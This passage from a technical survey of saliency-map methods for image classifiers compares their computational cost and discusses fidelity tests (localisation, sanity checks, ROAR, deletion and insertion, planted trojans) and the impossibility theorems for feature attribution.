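| Integrated gradients | 20–300 forward, 20–300 backward | 60–900 | Gradients |
| Mask optimisation (2017) | 300 forward, 300 backward | 900 | Gradients |
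| LIME | 5,000 forward | 5,000 | Outputs |
| RISE | 4,000 or 8,000 forward | 4,000 or 8,000 | Outputs |
| Explainer network, after training | None (one forward pass through the explainer) | Depends on the explainer's size | None |

In the third column, a forward pass plus a backward pass counts as three forward passes, which roughly matches the earlier estimates of the computation needed for a gradient.

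Later work mostly supports the original settings for the gradient methods. *AdaptGrad* reports that SmoothGrad's average settles at around 50 to 70 copies, close to the 50 that Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* found 128 steps sufficient for integrated gradients on AlexNet, after comparing smaller step counts with a 300-step result.

The figure for LIME comes from Fong and Vedaldi, who compare its 5,000 samples with the 300 iterations of their own method, mask optimisation. That is about 17 samples per iteration, but each iteration includes a backward pass, so LIME needs closer to 6 times as much computation. With the 1,000 samples that Petsiuk and colleagues used, the two methods need about the same amount.

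To make heatmaps for many classes of the same image, RISE and LIME can reuse the same altered copies, because a forward pass returns the probabilities of all classes at once. A class saliency map needs a new backward pass for each class, and mask optimisation needs a new search. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, RISE still takes at most 8,000 forward passes, while mask optimisation takes 300,000 forward and 300,000 backward passes.

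Some methods can also run their passes in parallel. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a GPU can process the steps of integrated gradients in batches, because all the images along the line are known in advance. A GPU can batch the copies in SmoothGrad, LIME and RISE for the same reason. Mask optimisation has to run its steps for one image in order, since each step starts from the previous step's mask.

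### Seconds per heatmap

Schinagl and colleagues timed several methods on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPU. They used the vision transformers ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 patches, and ViT-B/32, which divides it into 49. Metric-Driven Attributions is Walker and colleagues' search for the best deletion and insertion scores, and AHA is the trained explainer.

| Method | Seconds on ViT-B/16 | Seconds on ViT-B/32 |
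|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 | 0.763 |
| Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) | 1.167 | 0.416 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 13.645 | 1.803 |
| Trained explainer | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Trained explainer with three refinement steps | 0.547 | 0.212 |

On ViT-B/16, Metric-Driven Attributions takes about 850 times as long as the trained explainer. On ViT-B/32 it takes about 110 times as long, because the search has far fewer patches to try. The trained explainer takes the same time on both because it doesn't run the target model. The refined version is faster on ViT-B/32 because refinement runs the target model.

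The number of passes does not reliably predict how long ViT-CX takes. ViT-CX uses about 63 masks per image, compared with 1,024 runs for TIS, but is only about a quarter faster on ViT-B/16. Switching to ViT-B/32 makes TIS nearly three times as fast but hardly changes ViT-CX's speed. Most of ViT-CX's time probably goes to work other than these passes, such as merging similar masks.

Differences of a few thousandths of a second mean little here. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, Schinagl and colleagues report 0.005 seconds for their explainer and 0.004 for Grad-CAM. The explainer doesn't run the target model there either, so its drop from 0.016 seconds more likely reflects how they measured it than a real gain in speed.

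The timings don't include LIME or RISE. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network. With 5,000 samples on a laptop, it took under three seconds to explain a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, because each call to that model is much faster. Metric-Driven Attributions makes roughly 5,000 forward passes in 13.6 seconds, or about 2.7 milliseconds each. At that rate, LIME with 5,000 samples would take about 14 seconds on ViT-B/16, and RISE with 8,000 masks would take about 22 seconds, though larger batches could be faster.

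Shapley values can be slow to compute even for tiny images. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a time of about 27 seconds for a single 32-by-32-pixel image from CIFAR-10.

### When training an explainer pays off

Training the explainer for ViT-B/16 took Schinagl and colleagues about 4.5 hours, or 16,200 seconds, on four NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs. If another method takes $t_{\text{other}}$ seconds per heatmap and the explainer takes $t_{\text{expl}}$, the explainer has saved as much time as its training took after

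$$N = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{other}} - t_{\text{expl}}}$$

heatmaps. Against Metric-Driven Attributions, this gives 16,200 / (13.645 − 0.016), or about 1,190.

The 4.5 hours of training understate the computation used, because training ran on four GPUs that could have been drawing heatmaps with the slower method instead. Counting GPU time multiplies each break-even figure by about four. The factor is approximate because the researchers trained on one model of GPU and measured the timings on another.

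| Alternative to the explainer | Time for 50,000 heatmaps | Break-even, counting hours | Break-even, counting GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 12 minutes | Never | Never |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 hours | 69,000 | 276,000 |
| ViT-CX | 12 hours | 19,200 | 76,800 |
| TIS | 16 hours | 14,100 | 56,300 |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 7.9 days | 1,190 | 4,750 |

The explainer would take 13 minutes to produce 50,000 heatmaps, plus the training time. Grad-CAM is slightly faster per heatmap and needs no training, so the only reason to prefer the explainer is better heatmaps.

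With three refinement steps, each heatmap takes 0.547 seconds, which raises the hour-based break-even against TIS to about 26,100. The break-even against Metric-Driven Attributions changes little, to 1,240. Refined heatmaps never break even with integrated gradients, which take less than half as long.

Shorter training lowers all these figures. Schinagl and colleagues approximated the deletion and insertion curves with 16 steps each during training. Using eight steps cut the training time to about two hours with a small loss of quality, and lowered the break-even point to about 530 against Metric-Driven Attributions and 6,250 against TIS.

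A trained explainer must produce more explanations to break even when the rival method is faster. Chuang and colleagues give an example from a dataset about people's incomes, with 13 features per person. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, took 0.99 seconds per person with 4,000 samples, while a trained explainer called CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds. SHEAR, which speeds up the estimate for each person separately, took 0.014 seconds and was slightly more accurate than SHAP. A trained explainer would therefore need to produce about 70 times as many explanations to break even with SHEAR as with SHAP. CoRTX was also less accurate, with an error more than three times as large as that of SHAP or SHEAR.

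### Costs the timings leave out

The break-even figures include only one successful training run. Schinagl and colleagues also report results for three other grid settings and three other values of the temperature that controls how soft the ranking is. A team that repeated those six runs for its own classifier would need another 27 hours if each took 4.5 hours, and its break-even against Metric-Driven Attributions would rise from 1,190 to about 8,300 heatmaps. It could probably skip most of them, since the difference between the insertion and deletion scores only varied from 0.703 to 0.715 across temperatures.

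Methods that need no training still need tuning. Smilkov and colleagues found that the best noise level for SmoothGrad depends on the image, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of RISE masks separately for each network. Trying five noise levels for SmoothGrad takes five times as much computation as using one, and someone then has to judge which map is best.

Limited access to a classifier can rule out some methods. A person who can only send images to a company's classifier and read the probabilities it returns can use occlusion, LIME or RISE, but not class saliency maps, Grad-CAM, ViT-CX or TIS. If the company charges for each query, 8,000 masked copies cost 8,000 times as much as the prediction they explain.

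An explainer like AHA or Dabkowski and Gal's needs the target model's gradients during training but no access to the model afterwards. Someone with full access can therefore train the explainer and give it to people who have none. Explainers that predict Shapley values can learn from the model's outputs alone. All of these explainers need suitable training images, which Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable for a proprietary model. They suggest using refinement when data is missing, but refinement needs the model's gradients for every heatmap.

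The training also has to be repeated whenever the target model changes. A team that replaces its classifier every month and needs 1,000 heatmaps a month would never reach the break-even point of 1,190 heatmaps against Metric-Driven Attributions.

Reusing an explainer made for a similar model can delay retraining. Schinagl and colleagues applied the explainer for ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 and refined it for three steps on each image. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.739, above the 0.715 that ViT-B/16's own explainer reached without refinement, though refinement optimises both scores directly. On a related measure that also accounts for the size of the heatmap values, the reused explainer scored 9% lower than ViT-B/16's own. A refined heatmap takes about half as long to produce as one from TIS, so a team that already has a suitable explainer could save time over TIS from the first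 image.

### Spending more only where the explainer is likely to be wrong

An explainer with a low average error can still produce a few very poor explanations. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes using the explainer for most inputs and a slower sampling method for those where the explainer is likely to do badly. The paper gives two ways to predict which inputs those are.

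One method, deep uncertainty, trains the explainer several times from different random starting points and measures how much the resulting explanations disagree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained 20 copies. Training that many copies of an explainer as slow to train as AHA would take 90 hours on four GPUs. The other method, learned uncertainty, trains one small extra network to predict the explainer's squared error. The correct explanations usually take too much computation to obtain, so this network learns from the difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate.

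The user then chooses the coverage $\alpha$, the share of inputs that get only the explainer's output. If the sampling method takes $n$ passes through the target model, and the explainer's own pass counts as one, the average cost per explanation is

$$1 + (1-\alpha)\,n$$

If a sampling method takes 1,000 passes per input, an average budget of 101 passes per input allows it for at most one input in ten, so coverage must be at least 0.9.

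For those inputs, the method mixes the two explanations instead of discarding the explainer's output:

$$\lambda \times \text{explainer} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{sampled estimate}$$

Suppose the correct value for a region is 0.5. The explainer gives 0.3, and the sampled estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, so each has an average squared error of 0.04. An equal mix of the two gives 0.3 or 0.5, with squared errors of 0.04 and 0, which average 0.02. Monteiro Paes and colleagues group inputs with similar uncertainty and choose $\lambda$ for each group, using a separate sampled estimate in place of the unknown correct values.

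They tested the method on two datasets of tables and two of text, with Shapley values as the explanations. Both uncertainty measures identified inputs with poor explanations. When they kept only the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the explainer's mean squared error fell on every dataset:

| Dataset | All inputs | Half with the lowest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
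| News (article sharing) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp (restaurant and other reviews) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On two of the datasets, the sampled estimates were worse than the explainer's output, so replacing that output with them increased the error, while mixing the two reduced it. On Toxigen, the selective method with about 1,000 passes was more accurate than plain sampling with about 6,000.

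Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test image classifiers. For image classifiers, the closest match would be Covert and colleagues' explainer for Shapley values, with KernelSHAP as the slower method. A team could also refine only the AHA heatmaps that seem doubtful. On ViT-B/16, refining one heatmap in ten would take an average of 0.069 seconds per image, plus the time to estimate the uncertainty, compared with 0.547 seconds for refining all of them.

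Doubtful images would be hard to recognise. Twenty explainers trained on the same photographs could all fail to highlight a rare watermark, so their heatmaps would differ little despite being wrong. A learned uncertainty estimate could also be too low if few training images contained the watermark. Running the slower method on a small random sample of the images that seem safe would give a direct estimate of how often such errors go undetected.

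## Tests of whether a heatmap matches the model's decision process

The choice of test affects which heatmap method scores best. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) compared widely used methods on five kinds of test. None came first on all five, although Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most.

### Finding the object

Dabkowski and Gal compared heatmaps for GoogLeNet by how well they located objects. Each method received the photograph's true class. A heatmap counted as correct if the tightest box around its highlighted region and a box drawn by a person shared more than half of the total area they covered.

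| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Trained masking network | 36.9% |
| Feedback network | 38.7% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0% |
| Class saliency map | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 42.0% |
| Optimised mask (2017) | 43.1% |
| Box in the centre, covering half the image | 46.3% |
| CAM | 48.1% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8% |

Excitation backpropagation sends a signal back through positive weights only. The centred box uses no classifier, yet it beats two of the methods because many ImageNet photographs have one large object in the middle. A VGG network trained directly on human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3%, and the trained masking network came within three percentage points of that.

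This is good evidence that the masking network finds objects. Li and colleagues point out that it is evidence of fidelity only if the classifier bases its decision on the object itself. The classifier that detects polar bears by the surrounding snow doesn't meet this condition. Even when a classifier does use the object, a faithful heatmap may cover only a distinctive part, such as a dog's face, and so make a poor box.

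The Pointing Game avoids the second problem by checking only the brightest pixel, which counts as a hit if it falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it. Rebuffi and colleagues used it on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.6% on all photographs and 42.4% on a harder subset, in which the object filled less than a quarter of the picture and another class was also present. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% on all photographs and 82.3% on the harder ones, while the gradient scored 83.9% and 70.3%. The Grad-CAM and gradient scores are somewhat inflated because they use whichever network layer worked best for each method. The harder subset gives less credit for guessing the centre, but a heatmap that correctly shows the model relying on the background still counts as a miss.

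Dabkowski and Gal's crop score, which Chang and colleagues used to compare fillings, also involves the target model. If the box covers a fraction $a$ of the image and the classifier gives its enlarged contents a class probability of $p$, the score is

$$s(a,p) = \ln\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big) - \ln p$$

Lower scores are better. A crop that covers a quarter of the image and has a probability of 0.6 scores −0.88, while the whole image with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22. The minimum area fraction of 0.05 keeps tiny crops from producing extreme scores. Cropping also avoids mask artefacts because it adds no new edges inside the picture.

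On GoogLeNet, the average score was 1.366 for the whole image, 0.645 for the centred box, 0.451 for the class saliency map, 0.318 for the trained masking network and 0.284 for the human-drawn boxes. Nearly all of the centred box's advantage over the whole image comes from its size. Halving the area accounts for 0.69 of the 0.72 difference, so the crop hardly changed the classifier's confidence.

If the classifier needed snow to recognise the bear, the crop score would correctly penalise a tight box around the bear. But the score can be misleading when the evidence is scattered, because the crop must be a rectangle. If the snow lies in two opposite corners, even a perfectly accurate heatmap produces a crop of the whole picture and gets a poor score.

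Localisation tests can also rank methods differently from tests that edit the image. Schinagl and colleagues compared heatmaps for ViT-B/32 with object outlines. The average precision was 0.796 for Walker and colleagues' search, 0.790 for the trained explainer AHA and 0.705 for Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), but TIS did better than the search on both deletion and insertion for the same network.

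### Randomising the weights and the labels

A heatmap that explains what a network learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing and trained small networks on them. These networks memorised the wrong labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones, so their heatmaps should differ from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

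| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and breaks into pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays almost the same | Changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

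Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also stayed the same after weight randomisation. This matches Nie and colleagues' theory that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

The result for integrated gradients is mixed because multiplying gradients by pixel values can preserve the picture's pattern even when the gradients change. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.2 and 1. If the trained network's gradient is (3, −2, 1, 2), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.2, 2). If the randomised network's gradient is (−1, 2, −3, −1), the result is (0, 0, −0.6, −1). Without signs, both maps rank the pixels in the same order despite their very different gradients, because the ranking comes from the pixel values. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the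 maps still looked like the original.

Some heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any classifier. In a small convolutional network, for example, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. Pixels in a uniform area share the same pattern of active ReLUs and so get the same gradient, but the pattern changes at an edge. An edge can therefore show up in the gradient even when the network's weights are random.

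A heatmap method that fails these tests is seriously flawed as a tool for debugging a model, because its maps would look the same whatever the model had learned. Passing is weak evidence that a map matches the model's decision process, since a map of random numbers generated from the weights would change completely and pass, as would many noisy maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result also depends on the images. When an image contains one object on a plain background, a map has nothing else to highlight, so a good explanation of the trained network may look much like a map from a random one. The revised test puts a shape and a digit in the same image. It trains one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, and compares their maps with those of a random network. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object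 that determined the label, and so passed. From these checks alone, the paper finds no reason to prefer either method.

The revised test is more informative because it compares two working classifiers that need different parts of the same image. However, guided backpropagation could pass it while mostly reconstructing the features that the early layers keep. A network trained only to name shapes can discard the digit in those layers, so the digit would be missing from the heatmap either way. The method may behave worse on a network with 1,000 classes, which has to keep features of many more objects.

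### Comparing the maps for two classes

A related test keeps the network the same and changes the class being explained. Rebuffi and colleagues used VGG-16 to make two heatmaps for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one for the most probable class and one for the least probable, and computed the rank correlation between the two. They wanted a correlation near zero, since the least probable class is not in the picture and its heatmap should be uninformative.

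Guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation had correlations near 1 at every layer, so their maps hardly depended on the class. A version of excitation backpropagation that subtracts the map for "not this class" had correlations closest to zero. Grad-CAM and gradient times input had negative correlations, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the network treating evidence for one class as evidence against the other.

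For that reason, zero is a questionable target. If two classes have gradients of (6, −3) and (−6, 3), a map that shows them as exact opposites is accurate. The class saliency map takes absolute values and gives (6, 3) for both, so it would look insensitive to the class even though the gradient is not. Discarding signs can therefore cause some of a method's apparent insensitivity.

Rebuffi and colleagues' remedy is to take one small training step towards the chosen class before computing the heatmap. This step requires one more forward and backward pass, and it weakened the correlation for nearly every method. The heatmap is then computed on a slightly altered network.

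Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, made a harder comparison, between the maps for the two most probable classes. They measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map, and a method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They ran the test on correctly classified photographs from a sample of 1,000 per network.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
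|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The paper that proposes the test of overlap between heatmaps for different classes also introduces CASE, a variant of Grad-CAM. CASE uses a validation set to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average. If the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the average for the confused classes is (2, 0), the shared part is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 1). Because CASE removes shared evidence by design, its good result on the overlap test is not surprising.

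The results in the DenseNet column depend heavily on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just after it, where about 1,050 were active, every method except CASE and Score-CAM failed. Grad-CAM's test results therefore depend partly on a setting that many users never examine.

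High overlap can be legitimate. If the two most probable classes are similar breeds of dog, the face may be the best evidence for both. Williamson and colleagues found signs that the overlap test can conflict with another test, in which they masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured the fall in confidence. On VGG-19 the average fall was 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM, although the last two had failed the overlap test. Masking evidence that two breeds share can lower confidence more than masking what separates them. CASE is suited to explaining why the model chose one breed over another, while a map that includes shared evidence is suited to explaining why it chose a dog at all.

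### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the loss of evidence from the effect of unnatural edits in deletion tests. Their procedure, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
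3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. A larger fall means a better heatmap.

The new network was trained on images with grey patches, so the edited images resemble its training data. With 90% of pixels removed at random, the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar grey patches rather than from lost information.

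Hooker and colleagues found the same thing on an artificial dataset with 16 features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

On ImageNet and two other photograph datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies did no better than random. Two of its variants, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared (which squares each gradient before averaging), did far better.

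Squaring the single gradient, with no noisy copies, made it slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some values are negative, so the gradient that did worse than random must have kept its signs. The squared gradient ranks values by absolute size, as the class saliency map does, apart from how the map combines colour channels. The fairest reading of ROAR is therefore that the class saliency map does slightly better than random.

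These experiments took a lot of computation because Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 edited datasets. Some of these datasets kept the top pixels instead of removing them.

ROAR has a more basic limitation than the computation it requires, because it tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose again that a classifier recognises polar bears only by snow, and a heatmap correctly marks the snow. Once the snow is removed from every picture, a new network can learn to recognise the bear, so its accuracy hardly falls and the correct heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but not which of the features the original classifier used.

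The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. A heatmap that traces a bicycle leaves a bicycle-shaped grey patch, and a retrained network can learn to predict the class from that shape. Accuracy then stays high, so the precise map scores worse than a vague one. In the version that keeps the top pixels, the same effect gives better scores to heatmaps that encode the class in their choice of pixels, which EVAL-X penalises. A simple check for ROAR would be to train a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values, and see whether it can predict the class.

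ROAR also favours smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of it in place, while removing a solid patch takes it away. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, the masks optimised at a fixed area, did best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method, which limits how much information passes through the input. Blurring that method's maps closed the gap.

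Blurring a heatmap adds no information about the target model, so a test of fidelity should not reward it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that RemOve-And-Retrain reliably does, and calls this a persistent blurriness bias. It reports the same bias in ROAD, a later test that replaces removed pixels with a noisy blend of the surrounding ones. The bias may also partly explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well, since they tended to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels.

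### Deletion and insertion on a vision transformer

Schinagl and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of heatmap families, using ViT-B/16 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The deletion and insertion scores below are averages over their three reference images. For the last column, they multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, scaled between 0 and 1, and measured the percentage drop in class probability.

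| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| Walker and colleagues' search | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| Trained explainer (AHA) | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

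Without refinement, AHA has the best deletion score, but TIS beats it on insertion and average drop. The insertion result is striking because AHA was trained on both deletion and insertion, whereas TIS optimises neither.

The lead on deletion is also fragile, as the results for each reference image show:

| Reference image | Deletion: AHA | Deletion: TIS | Insertion: AHA | Insertion: TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
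| Black | 0.1195 | 0.1205 | 0.569 | 0.598 |
| Average colour | 0.1327 | 0.1331 | 0.599 | 0.628 |
| Blurred copy | 0.1621 | 0.1725 | 0.666 | 0.688 |

AHA and TIS are nearly tied on deletion when the reference is black or average-coloured. Almost nine tenths of AHA's average lead on deletion comes from the blurred reference. TIS's lead on insertion is steadier, at 0.02 to 0.03 for all three references.

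Even that lead disappears under another protocol. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 5,000 photographs that Walker and colleagues had used, all of them classified with high confidence. They used a black reference for deletion and a blur adjusted to each image for insertion. AHA scored 0.862 on insertion and TIS scored 0.761. The classifier and methods were the same, but both the photographs and the reference images had changed, so it isn't clear which change reversed the ranking.

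Average drop has a different flaw, which is that it depends on how bright the heatmap is overall and not just on how it ranks parts of the image. A heatmap that equals 1 almost everywhere leaves the photograph nearly untouched, so the drop is close to zero even though the map explains nothing. This probably explains why Walker and colleagues' search scores poorly on average drop. It ranks patches well but gives most of its weight to a few of them, which darkens the rest of the picture.

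Combining the scores doesn't produce a stable winner either, since each of the three methods comes first on one measure. Insertion minus deletion on all 50,000 photographs puts TIS first (0.496), followed by AHA (0.473) and the search (0.456). On the smaller set, a version of these scores that also takes account of the heatmap's values puts the search first (0.497), followed by AHA (0.471) and TIS (0.230). ROAD puts AHA first (0.555), followed by TIS (0.543) and the search (0.498).

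Larger differences are more trustworthy. AHA and TIS both beat Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on deletion and insertion with every reference image, but this result depends on the network. On ConvNeXt Small, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a better insertion score than AHA (0.627 against 0.591), even though AHA had trained on that score. AHA was much better on deletion (0.174 against 0.275).

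Schinagl and colleagues left out LIME, RISE, the 2017 optimised masks and the class saliency map, so their results don't show how these methods compare with a trained explainer.

### Planting a feature with a known answer

Researchers can get closer to a correct answer by building the classifier's evidence themselves. The BAM dataset, which Li and colleagues used in their comparison, pastes objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes. One classifier learns to name the object and another to name the scene, from the same pictures. The test averages the heatmap $E$ over the pixels of the pasted object, which a mask $M$ marks with ones:

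$$S(f, I) = \frac{\sum_u E(u)\,M(u)}{\sum_u M(u)}$$

It then subtracts the scene classifier's average from the object classifier's. If the dog's pixels average 0.8 for the object classifier and 0.3 for the scene classifier, the difference is 0.5. An edge detector would give the same map for both classifiers, so the difference would be zero. This is close to the experiment needed to settle whether trained explainers follow the target model or just mark objects, but the two classifiers here perform different tasks.

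A stronger version of the test is to plant a trojan, a hidden rule that makes a network output a chosen class whenever a particular trigger appears. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans triggered by small patches, visual styles or natural objects. The 16 heatmap methods they tried often failed to identify the trigger, even in images that contained it. The task is harder in real use, because someone looking for an unknown trojan may have no image that contains the trigger. Heatmaps are also unsuited to finding visual styles, which cover the whole image.

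*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses the problem of unnatural edits by using computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The researchers can remove a beak and redraw the scene without leaving a grey patch. They use the change in the class score to estimate how much the beak mattered, then compare that estimate with the heatmap's total for the beak. They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Like occlusion, removing one part at a time misses duplicated evidence.

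Schinagl and colleagues did the same kind of test when they added a white circle to pictures of sunglasses, but one planted cue is not enough to calculate a failure rate.

Tests with planted features give the best available evidence of whether a method can expose a shortcut, provided the researchers confirm that the network uses the feature. Success in these tests may not carry over to other shortcuts, because a bright patch that decides the class by itself is easier to find than a faint texture that contributes a little to many decisions.

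### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Experiments can't cover every network, but a proof can show what a heatmap fails to guarantee. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove such results for methods that meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the heatmap's values add up to the model's output minus its output for the baseline, or minus its average output if there are several baselines.
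- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the value that the method would give it for its own function alone.

They also assume that the possible models are varied enough, which is true of ordinary neural networks. Under these conditions, someone who sees only the heatmap can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature raises the output.

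Two functions of a single pixel show why:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Both functions output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the pixel's heatmap value at $x = 1$ to be 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$, brightening the pixel slightly raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Any rule that reads a positive heatmap value as "brighter means more probable", or as the opposite, is therefore wrong for one of the two functions.

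With several pixels, completeness alone doesn't determine how credit is divided among them, but adding linearity does. If the score is $f(x_1) + f(x_2)$ and both pixels equal 1, the heatmap is (1, 1). Replacing the first $f$ with $g$ leaves the heatmap the same but reverses the effect of brightening pixel 1 on the score.

The theorems cover integrated gradients, expected gradients and exact Shapley values. An explainer network that predicts Shapley values has the same limitation to the extent that its predictions are accurate. The theorems do not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME, Grad-CAM, RISE, optimised masks or trained masking networks, none of which is complete in general. The proof therefore doesn't show whether these methods are reliable.

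The gradient correctly shows how a small change in the pixel affects the output, because its value at $x = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. The class saliency map discards the sign and shows 1 for both, so it doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall. Using the gradient of $g$ to estimate the effect of removing the pixel gives the wrong result. It implies that fading the pixel from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2, but the output falls to 0. Integrated gradients give the correct change of 1.

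These results describe the worst case. A trained classifier may behave better than $g$, but no one can tell from the heatmap alone whether it does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly. For $g$, one extra forward pass at $x = 1.1$ gives 0.9, which shows that brightening the pixel lowers the output. Another at $x = 0$ shows the effect of removing the pixel.
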